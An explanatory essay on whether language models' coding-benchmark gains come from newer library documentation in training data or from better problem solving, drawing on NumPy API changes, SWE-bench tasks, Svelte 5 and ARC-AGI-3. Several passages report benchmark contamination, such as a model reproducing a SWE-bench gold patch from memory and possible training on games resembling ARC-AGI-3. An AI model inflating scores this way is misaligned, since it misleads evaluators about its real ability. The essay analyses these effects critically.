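# How much of language models' coding progress comes from newer training data about software libraries

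## Software libraries, training cutoffs and coding benchmarks

A large language model learns to produce text, including computer code, from a very large collection of existing text. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI release new models every few months. The new models usually score higher on coding tests than the ones they replace, and they have usually learned from more recent text. Training data that run into 2026 include software released after the previous model's data ended, along with manuals and example programs for it. Part of the newer model's higher score may come from this material, and part from a better ability to work out solutions. Researchers disagree about how large each part is.

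### Libraries, versions and APIs

Programmers seldom write everything themselves. They import libraries, which are reusable code that other people have published, such as Django for building websites or PyTorch for training neural networks. A library's maintainers release it in numbered versions, and a program that runs on one version may break on the next.

Programmers use a library through its APIs (application programming interfaces). Here, an API means a single function, class or method that the library offers, including its name and its parameters (the values a caller passes in). Maintainers add APIs, remove them and change their parameters. Before removing an API, they normally deprecate it, meaning it still works for a few versions but prints a warning.

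For example, NumPy, a Python library for calculating with arrays of numbers, had a function called `np.trapz` that estimated the area under a curve from a series of heights. The maintainers deprecated that name in version 2.0 in favour of `np.trapezoid` and removed it in version 2.4.0.

```python
import numpy as np

heights = [0, 1, 4]
np.trapz(heights)       # NumPy 2.3: 3.0, with a warning
                        # NumPy 2.4: AttributeError
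np.trapezoid(heights)   # 3.0 in both
```

Both calls do the same mathematics, but someone who understands it perfectly and knows only the old name still gets an error on NumPy 2.4. The same release also removed the `newshape` parameter from `np.reshape`, as well as a misspelt parameter, `delimitor`, whose correct spelling had long been available. A programmer can't work out which spelling a given version accepts by reasoning about arrays, and has to remember it, look it up, or run the code and read the error message.

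A stable API stays identical in all the versions that a study covers. An evolving API is one that the maintainers added, removed or changed within that range. The same API can therefore be stable in one study and evolving in another. For example, `np.trapz` is stable in a study of NumPy versions 2.1 to 2.3 but evolving in one that also includes 2.4.

### How a model comes to know an API

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true continuation more probable. If the text includes many programs with the call `np.trapezoid(y, x)`, the model becomes more likely to produce that name, with the arguments in that order, where a program needs the area under a curve. The model learns an API from what people have written about it or with it, and does not store a copy of NumPy or a table of its versions.

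Training data about software libraries takes several forms. Documentation lists names and parameters, and release notes record what changed in each version. Forum answers tend to show a common mistake and its fix. Public code shows a library's API in use, but mostly in the version that was current when the programmer wrote it.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that the text data for its model Claude Opus 5 exceeds 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It lists technical documentation and open-source software among the material that Anthropic's web crawler gathered, and says that other data came from GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects. The summary does not name forums or release notes, but it says that the crawler may encounter most kinds of public web page. It also lists coding sessions from users who allow their use, and text that other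 models generated. Information about a new library version can therefore reach a model through users' coding sessions as well as through documentation.

### Published cutoffs

A model's training cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists these dates back to Claude Opus 3. For recent models, developers publish the dates on specification pages, such as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, or in model cards (fact sheets that accompany a release), such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

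| Developer | Model | Published cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 |

A new model version can move the training cutoff forward by several months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 for a model released on June 9 of that year. Fable 5.1 followed twelve weeks later with data to June, which added five months of software history. Library releases often fall into such gaps. On June 21, NumPy (2026) released version 2.5.0, which removed many more of the functions it had deprecated in 2.0. GPT-6 Astra's training data had ended seven weeks earlier, so the model cannot have learned from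 the final release notes.

The delay between cutoff and release also seems to have shrunk, at least at Anthropic. Simon Willison's *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025) reported a March 2025 cutoff for Opus 4.5, which was released about eight months later, in November. The delay for Fable 5.1 was two or three months.

Some new models have the same training cutoff as their predecessors. Google's *Gemini models* gives January 2025 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's *Models overview* appears to give June 2026 for both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2, the latter from November 2026. If the later model in such a pair scores higher, library versions released after the shared cutoff cannot be the reason, although the developer may have gathered more text from before the cutoff.

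Training cutoff dates are also imprecise. Anthropic distinguishes the end of a model's training data from its "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which its knowledge is fullest. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the training data ends in July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff is February 2025. The effective cutoff, the date up to which a model knows a given kind of material well, can be even earlier. Google DeepMind warns that in some domains Gemini 3.8 Flash may know nothing later than January 2025.

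### Coding benchmarks and their scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most coding benchmarks score answers by running the model's code on prepared inputs and checking the results. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems for which the model's code passes every test in one attempt.

A model's output varies from run to run, so testers often collect several attempts at each problem and average them. With *N* problems, *n* attempts at each, and *c<sub>i</sub>* successful attempts at problem *i*,

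$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{n}$$

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of contest problems, has the model write ten programs for each problem and scores the problem by the fraction that pass. If seven of the ten pass, the problem contributes 0.7. The average across problems therefore estimates how the model would do with one attempt at each, rather than with the best of ten.

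In the simplest benchmarks, the model writes short functions. HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, has 164 of these problems, all in Python. The model receives the function's name, parameters and a description of what it should do, and writes the body. In one problem, the function must check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Hidden tests check the model's code, but they are not always thorough. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fuller set of tests lowered models' scores by 8 percent.

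Contest problems are harder but similar in form. For LiveCodeBench, Jain and colleagues collected 612 problems from contests held between May 2023 and August 2024 on three programming competition sites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Each problem has a statement, a few worked examples and, on average, more than 18 hidden tests. In one problem, the model must find which elements of a list occur most often and add up their occurrences, so for 1, 3, 3, 4, 4 the answer is 4. The benchmark records the date of every contest, so testers can select problems that appeared after a model's training cutoff. It also includes tasks other than writing a program from scratch, such as one in which the model is given its own faulty program and the error message and must repair the program.

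HumanEval and LiveCodeBench require little knowledge of third-party libraries. To solve their problems, a model has to know Python, which changes slowly, and work out an algorithm. Newer library documentation is therefore unlikely to explain much of a gain on either benchmark, though some of the gain may come from the model having seen the problems in training.

Library-use benchmarks differ because their tasks call for particular APIs. DS-1000, from 2022, has a thousand data-science problems covering seven Python libraries, including NumPy and PyTorch. Answers are again scored by running them, so the result can depend on which library version is installed. For example, an answer that calls `np.trapz` passes with NumPy 2.3 but fails with NumPy 2.4. Results also depend on whether the test is closed-book, where the model relies on what it learned about the library in training, or open-book,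 where it receives the relevant documentation with the task.

### Repairing a repository: SWE-bench

SWE-bench, the benchmark that developers have quoted most in recent years, is closer to a programmer's everyday work. It appeared in 2023 and draws its tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. In such a project, a user reports a fault in a written "issue", and a contributor then proposes a code change to fix it. If the maintainers accept the change, SWE-bench turns the issue and its fix into a test. OpenAI later had software engineers check 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers checking each, and in August 2024 it released 500 sound ones as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the post in which the company gave up the benchmark, describes the procedure and several of the tasks.

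One of these, django-11451, concerns the Django method that checks a user's login. According to the issue, the method queries the database even when there is no username. The model receives the issue text and the repository (the project's complete files) as it was just before the fix. It has to find the right place in the code, decide what to change and submit a patch, which is a list of lines to add and delete.

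Next the testing program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first group fail on the unrepaired code and pass once the fault is fixed. Tests in the second group pass both before and after a correct repair, so they detect patches that break something else. The model solves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

The original human fix goes by the name of the gold patch. For django-11451 it adds two lines:

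```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

They come just before the database query, so a login attempt without a name or a password ends before the query runs. The model does not see the gold patch either, and any patch that passes the tests counts, even if it looks nothing like the gold patch.

Some hidden tests check for details that the issue text leaves out. In pylint-4551, a task from a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A patch that fixes the problem but gives the function another name fails. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and 35.5% of them had tests that were too narrow in this way. On tasks like these, a model that has memorized the original fix has a large advantage over one that can only diagnose the fault.

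### Contamination and library coverage

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's tasks, solutions or hidden tests appear in a model's training data. OpenAI demonstrated it with the task django-11451. Its model GPT-5.2 was given the task's number and a fragment of the issue, but not the repository, and wrote the two lines of the gold patch, though it placed them a few lines too early in the method.

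Library coverage is the amount of legitimate documentation and example code for a library version in the training data. A model can learn `np.trapezoid` from NumPy's manual without seeing the test question. That knowledge is just as useful in other programs that need the area under a curve, whereas the two lines from django-11451 are of little use elsewhere.

Coverage is useful to someone choosing a model to work with and contamination is nearly useless, but either can raise a benchmark score. Both tend to grow as the training cutoff moves later, because a longer stretch of the public internet contains more manuals and more copies of the benchmark. Together they make up a model's exposure. A score also depends on problem solving, which is what a model can do with the information in front of it. Claims that a newer model "reasons" better about code are claims about problem solving in this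 sense.

In repository repair, training on a library is harder to distinguish from training on benchmark answers, because the projects under repair include widely used libraries. Today's Django source code contains the fix from django-11451, so a developer who trains a model on that code to help people build websites also trains it on the answer to that task.

Another Django task, django-14725, is harder to classify. Its hidden tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue text does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a parameter of this name was added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI treats this as a sign of contamination, but the knowledge seems to come from Django's release notes, which are ordinary documentation. For someone building a website with Django 4.1, it would just be knowledge of the library. It reveals the answer here only because the task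 is to build the feature that the notes describe.

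## The case that newer training data explains part of the gains

People usually compare an old model with a new one by the difference between their scores. Newer training data can account for part of that difference even if the two models are equally good at problem solving.

1. A new model usually has a later training cutoff than the model it replaces.
2. Text from the added months includes documentation and example code for recent library versions, as well as more copies of public benchmark tasks. A later cutoff therefore usually brings more exposure.
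3. On some coding tasks, more exposure makes a model more likely to succeed even if its problem solving stays the same.
4. Coding benchmarks and everyday programming both include tasks of this kind.
5. So part of the gain from an old model to a new one usually comes from exposure.

This argument is stronger than the complaint that new models have simply read more. Evidence that models have improved at problem solving doesn't refute it, because it is compatible with any amount of such improvement. Premise 3 is close to certain, since no amount of skill with arrays would let a model work out a name like `np.trapezoid`. The main dispute is over premise 4, specifically how many tasks depend on recent library knowledge. The conclusion would be true but hardly matter if one task in a hundred did, and it would matter a great deal if forty did.

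### Release dates and cutoffs rise together

Developers' published dates and outside measurements both support the first premise. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that estimates when a model's knowledge ends, gives August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 and December 2024 for Claude Sonnet 4. These estimates are sixteen months apart, and Anthropic released the models a little over fourteen months apart. The test also found an earlier boundary for each model, which suggests that a model's knowledge becomes sparser before it ends.

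A model's release date is only loosely linked to the boundaries the test finds, though. Amazon released its models Nova Lite and Nova Pro together in December 2024, yet the latest boundary the test found was February 2023 for Lite and May 2024 for Pro.

When problem solving and exposure both improve with each release, nobody can tell from the scores alone which of them produced a gain. In symbols,

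$$\Delta S = \Delta S_{\text{solving}} + \Delta S_{\text{exposure}}$$

and the comparison supplies only the left-hand side. A rise of 18 points could be 18 + 0, 0 + 18 or anything in between. Adding more models to the comparison doesn't help much if each one has both a later cutoff and better problem solving than the one before.

The direct remedy is to train models and change one thing at a time. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), a blog post, proposed combining old and new training methods with old and new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small experiment of this kind. The experimenters took one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations from scratch, and worked out how much computation each needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Switching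 from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computation by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design.

So data can matter more than design, at least in small models, and experimenters can measure the two effects separately. But the experiment doesn't measure the effect of newer library documentation. Most of the text collections were different selections from the same crawl of the web, and the later ones did better largely because of better filtering. One collection that included code from GitHub did worse than ordinary web text on these tests, though the experimenters expect very different results on coding benchmarks. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment with Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra because they don't have the training data or methods.

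### Three routes from newer data to a higher score

Newer training data can raise a model's score by including leaked tasks, documentation that happens to contain a task's answer, or general coverage of a library version.

The simplest way newer training data can raise a model's score is by including the solution to a benchmark task. GPT-5.2, for example, wrote the fix for django-11451 without seeing the repository, and OpenAI found signs of such memorization in every frontier model it tested. A fix from an open-source project can enter the training data when the maintainers publish it, and again when other people copy the benchmark. A model can have memorized a fix only if its training cutoff falls after the fix was published.

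django-14725 is the clearest example of a task whose answer appears in documentation. It concerns Django's model formsets, which put several forms on one web page so a visitor can edit several database records at once. The task is to let visitors edit existing records without adding new ones. The maintainers' fix adds a parameter named `edit_only`, and the hidden tests use that name.

```python
# The call that the hidden tests make
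modelformset_factory(Author, fields="__all__", edit_only=True)

# The same feature under another name
modelformset_factory(Author, fields="__all__", allow_new=False)
```

A patch could implement `allow_new` correctly and still fail, because the tests would call the function with an `edit_only` argument. The function would have no such parameter, so Python would raise an error. A model might guess the name, since the issue mentions an "edit only" view.

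GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter's name from memory, so it didn't have to guess. It inferred the rest. Its reasoning identified the repository as a 2022 development version of Django 4.1, which meant the code might be older than the parameter. It then decided to add the parameter because the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI doesn't report how the model would have performed without that memory.

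The task came up when OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified, and the best score on the benchmark had risen by 6 points in the previous six months. The similarity between the two figures may be a coincidence, since OpenAI doesn't say how many of those tasks earlier models had also solved.

Release dates limit how much of a recent gain this route can explain. Django 4.1 came out in August 2022, so even Claude Opus 3, with training data to August 2023, could have learned about `edit_only`. SWE-bench dates from 2023, and its fixes are older. For two models released in 2025 and 2026, the later cutoff adds more tutorials and example code about these features, but the release notes could already have been in both models' training data. Documentation gives the newer model a clear advantage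 only if the feature appeared between the two cutoffs.

### Library coverage in a benchmark of 100 tasks

General coverage of a library in the training data can raise a model's score even if the data contain no answers to the benchmark's tasks. Consider a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, where 60 need functions that have existed for years and 40 need functions that libraries added in 2025. An older model's training data end in 2024, and a newer model's end in 2026.

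| | 60 tasks on old functions | 40 tasks on new functions | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 42 (70%) | 8 (20%) | 50 |
| New model | 42 (70%) | 26 (65%) | 68 |

The two models do equally well on the old functions, so the whole 18-point rise in the total comes from the new ones. The old model still solves eight tasks that use functions missing from its training data, perhaps because it gives a new function the same parameters as an older one and they turn out to be correct.

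The total score doesn't show whether the new model became much better at programming or learned about the 2025 releases. A different model could also score 68 by solving all 60 tasks on old functions and still only eight of the tasks on the 2025 releases. All of its improvement would be on familiar material.

With the success rates in the table, each new-function task adds 0.45 points to the expected gain, so the gain depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Forty in a hundred is probably too high. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tracked the APIs of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy across 29 library versions and found that 33 to 71 percent were evolving, depending on the library. But in a test built from calls in real projects' code, only about 15 to 18 percent of the APIs were evolving. Even that figure includes APIs that changed or disappeared, as well as new ones. With 15 new-function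 tasks in a hundred, the gain in the example shrinks from 18 points to about 7.

The mix also affects the old model's score. It would have scored 70 on a 2024 benchmark with only old functions. The model is the same, so its score of 50 on the later benchmark reflects a change in the libraries.

### Why better coverage can look like intelligence

Svelte, a framework for building web pages, is a good example of what users run into. (A framework is a library that also sets the overall structure of a program.) Version 5, released in October 2024, introduced "runes", special markers that begin with a dollar sign. This is how a button that counts clicks changed:

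```html
<!-- Svelte 4 -->
<script>
  let count = 0;
</script>
<button on:click={() => count++}>{count}</button>

<!-- Svelte 5 -->
<script>
  let count = $state(0);
</script>
<button onclick={() => count++}>{count}</button>
```

Khromov (2025), in *This AI model writes Svelte 5 code PERFECTLY*, wrote that most models struggle with Svelte 5 because their training data contain too little of the new syntax. Khromov, a web developer, had built the SvelteBench benchmark to measure this problem. He said on the podcast Svelte Radio that he struggled for about two weeks when he first tried to write Svelte 5 with AI help. The framework had changed little in the five years before version 5, so models had plenty of old code to learn from. Ricciuti (2026), in *How I Taught LLMs How to Svelte*, called it unfortunate that the version 5 rewrite came just before models became good at code.

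A later cutoff doesn't always fix the problem. According to the guide *Better AI LLM assistance for Svelte 5 and SvelteKit*, a model may lack information about a new feature, or it may have that information and still mix old and new syntax because its training data contains more examples of the old. The mixed code can fail even when each part would work in its own version. For instance, a component that uses `$state` can't also use `export let`, the Svelte 4 way of receiving a value from outside.

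Programmers discussed training cutoffs when Anthropic released Claude 4 on May 22, 2025. Willison's *Updated Anthropic model comparison table* (2025) called the model's March 2025 cutoff "really impressive", the most recent of any popular model at the time. In *Claude 4* (2025), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter hoped the model would finally know Svelte 5. Another replied that Claude had known it for some time but kept mixing it with Svelte 4. A third had had trouble with version 4 of the styling library Tailwind CSS, and asked the new model which version it knew. It answered 3.4. This answer is weak evidence, because what models report about their own knowledge is unreliable. In the *LLMLagBench* comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 gave its own cutoff as April 2024, nine months earlier than the developer's date listed there.

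In the same thread, a user named drogus described the pattern that the argument predicts. Drogus found that the cutoff hardly mattered for APIs that had been stable for years. But with libraries that had changed significantly since the cutoff, models tended to do things the old way, even after drogus gave them a link to new examples.

Models have had similar trouble with Next.js, another web framework. In January 2026, Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reported that current models' training data lacked several Next.js 16 APIs, and that coding agents wrote incorrect code or fell back on older patterns. On a project that uses an older version, a model may also suggest an API that version lacks. To warn models, Next.js now adds a note for AI agents to users' projects under the heading "This is NOT the Next.js you know", according to its *Next 16.3 AI improvements*.

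A user could easily mistake gaps in a model's training data for a lack of intelligence. A model whose training data doesn't adequately cover the current version of a library writes fluent, confident code for the wrong version. The user runs it, gets an error and explains the change, but a few steps later the model goes back to the old syntax. A human colleague who kept repeating a corrected mistake would seem slow. When the next model writes the current syntax at the first attempt, the problem disappears, and the user can't see the training data that would explain why.

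SvelteBench illustrates how misleading such an impression could be. Speakers on Svelte Radio put OpenAI's GPT-4.1 near the bottom of the ranking, below some models small enough to run on a phone. They suspected that OpenAI had tuned its models for React, a more widely used rival. The ranking probably doesn't mean that the phone-sized models were better at problem solving in general.

Still, these developers knew that their frameworks had changed, and they mostly blamed the training data. Their reports are good evidence that missing coverage causes problems, but much weaker evidence that users mistake better coverage for greater intelligence. Someone who hadn't followed the release of Svelte 5 would be more likely to make that mistake, though none of the reports describes such a case.

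### Who holds the view, and how strongly

The full argument doesn't seem to have a single originator. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) made an early statement of one part of it in *VersiCode*. They found that models did worse on more recently released APIs, concluded that the models' programming knowledge was outdated, and recommended faster adaptation to new libraries. They didn't argue that newer data might explain the apparent progress of newer models.

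Cipollone and colleagues found that newer model generations lose less performance on evolving APIs, and suggested that both scale and more recent training data were responsible. Their comparison can't separate the two effects, since the newer models may well have been both larger and trained on more recent data.

In February 2026, OpenAI made a stronger claim about a single benchmark, writing that improvements on SWE-bench Verified "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark" in training. This claim is about contamination, so it doesn't support the idea that knowledge of new library versions drives the scores. It also doesn't extend to other benchmarks.

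Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025) make the most sweeping version of this case in *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, where they argue that models' success on coding problems comes "from memorization rather than reasoning". The four premises above don't support a claim that strong, because a model can rely on memory for some tasks and work out the rest.

A related view is that better data drive much of AI progress in general. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* attributes a large share of progress, "but certainly not all", to data that developers have matched more closely to the abilities they want to test. The post draws on its author's experience in the field, and the author concedes that the evidence is "theoretically just vibes". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests more tentatively that most progress in software,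 as opposed to computing power, "might actually be due to data quality improvements". *Against credulous AI hype* adds that training material can raise a score a great deal just by resembling the test, even if the answers never leaked.

These claims are about the quality and relevance of data, which can improve without a later cutoff. For example, a developer could buy thousands of new practice problems that use only old library functions. The resulting gain would come from the data, but not from information about newer libraries.

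### How much the argument leaves unexplained

This argument supports the claim that newer training data explains part of the gain, but it doesn't show that the part is large. Suppose the new model in the 100-task example had solved 80 percent of the tasks on old functions instead of 70 percent. Its total would be 74, and 6 of the 24 points gained would come from functions that both models could have learned. Training data about the 2025 releases couldn't explain those 6 points, but leaked tasks or better problem solving might.

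Real examples include gains on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, and gains between models that seem to share a training cutoff, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

Missing coverage may also matter less when a model works as an agent that can read a project's files and run code. Willison was surprised that coding agents did fine in existing projects whose libraries were too new or too private to be in the training data, because he had expected them to work best with old, well-known technology. The agents read examples already in the project, then tested and corrected their own code. An agent that can do this gets some of the benefit of a later training cutoff, and how much it gets depends on how well it solves problems.

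## The case that the gains mainly reflect better problem solving

Newer models may score higher simply because they are better at tracing a fault, planning a repair and checking it. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which builds tests of reasoning, credits the success of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex to advances in reasoning between late 2024 and late 2025. On this view, newer models would have made most of their gains even if software libraries had stopped changing in 2023. SWE-bench comes close to testing this, because the library code in it no longer changes.

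### Newer models on old tasks

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 code changes that maintainers had already accepted, chosen from about 90,000 proposed to twelve Python projects. The benchmark came out in October 2023, so every project version in it is at least that old. Any model with training data into 2024 could have been trained on material about all of those versions, and so could its successor. If the successor scores higher, documentation for newer versions can't be the direct cause, because no task needs a newer version.

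Scores on these old tasks still rose substantially. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, studied five models' attempts at 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks that all used the same test software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, produced 30 patches that passed the hidden tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, produced 63. Both models' training data extends past October 2023.

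Many early failures also had little to do with missing documentation. In one task, Sphinx, a program that generates manuals from code, formatted a section wrongly when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues trained for the benchmark, found the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The correct fix checks the setting first, as another function in the same file already did. The model's input included that file, so its mistake was a failure of problem solving.

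However, a later training cutoff can still help with old code, because people keep writing tutorials about it and copying the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI similarly attributes the contamination it found to how widely people use and discuss these projects' code and release notes, which makes it hard for developers to keep the answers out of training data.

Jimenez and colleagues checked for such an effect at the start. They told the models which files to edit and compared tasks from before 2023 with later ones. Claude 2 solved 4.87 percent of the earlier tasks and 4.23 percent of the later ones, and most of the other models showed a similarly small difference. The researchers concluded that models were unlikely to be cheating by reproducing a more recent version of the project. But a model that solves fewer than one task in twenty can't be getting much help from memory, so the result is weak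 evidence about the far stronger models that OpenAI tested in 2026. The dates rule out newer library versions as a direct cause of the gains on SWE-bench, but not contamination or fuller coverage of the old versions.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 allow a cleaner comparison because both seem to have a training cutoff of June 2026. Anthropic released them about ten weeks apart. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the newer model raised the score from 32.4 to 49.1 percent on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 and from 56.3 to 69.9 percent on another, FrontierSWE v2. Anthropic may have changed the training data in other ways, but these gains are some of the best evidence that coding scores can rise quickly without newer training data about libraries.

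### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

If models had only learned more about libraries, they should have improved little on tasks where libraries hardly matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of such tasks, in which a model plays small, turn-based games. The model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. It knows from the instructions that it should win the game, but it has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

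The games' designers left out words, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". The games assume only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide, so no software manual would help a player. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs. If a strong human tester finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is

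$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 gets 25 percent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. A total of 79 percent therefore doesn't mean that the model won 79 percent of the games.

When the test appeared in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.50 percent. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored lower, with 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). Scores then rose quickly, to 30.2 percent in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and 62.7 percent for a model from September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize's figure quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets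 Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79 percent, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

| Model's date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score, standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 or earlier | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
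| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

The standard ARC-AGI-3 setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Other setups produce much higher scores from the same model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the test software kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. With the same two features, GPT-6 Astra rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100 percent for GPT-6.2 and 97.72 percent for Fable 5.2, apparently with setups of this kind.

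Scores also depend on how long a model spends reasoning. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort and 62.7 percent at the maximum, though it scored 35.2 percent with reasoning switched off, which is higher than at low effort. The training data were the same in every run. When a newer coding model also gets better software around it or more time to reason, some of its lead over an older model can come from those advantages rather than from its training data.

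Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, intentionally or not, with the two earlier ARC tests. Those tests represent colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour names in its reasoning even though the prompt never said which number stood for which colour. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers keep the scored games private and deliberately made them different from the 25 public ones. This makes it difficult to memorize answers, but a developer can still generate thousands of new games in the same format to train on.

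The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes some evidence of such practice. Opus 5 was the first leading model built after the format became public. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with familiar mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole.

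So the rise on ARC-AGI-3 probably overstates how much models improved at unfamiliar problems in general. But even if practice on similar games produced half of the rise, knowledge of software libraries would have contributed almost nothing to it.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on work much closer to an ordinary job. Most of its 240 projects came from freelancers on the site Upwork, in fields such as product design, architecture, video production and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. An agent receives the written brief and the client's files and has to deliver finished work. Human judges compare the result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional.

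In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Leaked answers probably don't explain the increase, because 230 of the projects are private and none of the project descriptions turn up in a web search.

Library knowledge matters more here than in ARC-AGI-3. An agent that builds a game or analyses a client's data has to write code, and it may use a library to produce a drawing or a video. But the researchers excluded back-end development (the server side of websites and apps) because judges couldn't easily check it in a browser. Knowing a function's current name also does little to make a design acceptable to a client. Fable 5.1 scored only 17.9 percent, so the score more than doubled between two models that seem to share a training cutoff.

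### Agents can look up what they don't know

A coding agent can run commands on a computer where the library is already installed. Suppose its training data ended before NumPy replaced `np.trapz`, and it has to find the area under a curve with NumPy 2.4:

```python
np.trapz(heights)                         # AttributeError
[n for n in dir(np) if "trap" in n]       # ['trapezoid']
np.trapezoid(heights)                     # 3.0
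```

The first line fails. The second lists the names in NumPy that contain "trap", and the third uses the one it finds. The agent could also open NumPy's source code and read the function's parameters. This takes a few seconds, and the installed copy is always the version that the program will use, whereas a model's training data may describe a different one. An agent can therefore look up some of what many tests seem to require it to remember. The skill that matters is noticing the error, searching in a sensible place and checking the repair.

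In a separate ARC-AGI-3 experiment by ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra did something similar with a maze game whose rules it didn't know. The setup let it run code, and it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for moving guards. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. An agent that can do this for undocumented rules can presumably learn a good deal about an unfamiliar library by experiment.

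Looking things up helps less when nothing visibly fails. If a new version of a library changes a default setting, old code may run without an error but return a different number. An agent also won't search for a new feature it has no reason to suspect exists, and it may write fifty lines to replace a function the library already offers. Older agents can also run code and read files, so access to the library doesn't by itself explain why newer agents do better. Comparisons that give every model the same documentation address that question more directly.

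### How much of a coding gain this explains

These results show that models have clearly become better at solving problems, not just more knowledgeable about libraries. But improvements on games or design work don't show how much of an improvement on a coding benchmark comes from better problem solving.

An older model might have been able to solve most of the coding tasks, and have failed mainly because it didn't know the names of new functions. Tests on altered programs come closer to measuring how much of the gains comes from better problem solving, because remembering the original programs helps less.

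The ARC Prize Foundation argues that current reasoning models do well only in fields where the underlying model already knows enough and a computer can check the answers. Programming meets both conditions, since tests can check code automatically. If the foundation is right, developers may need better training data about a library before they can train a model to solve problems with it. Some of the gain would then depend on both better data and better problem solving, and crediting that part to either one alone would be misleading.

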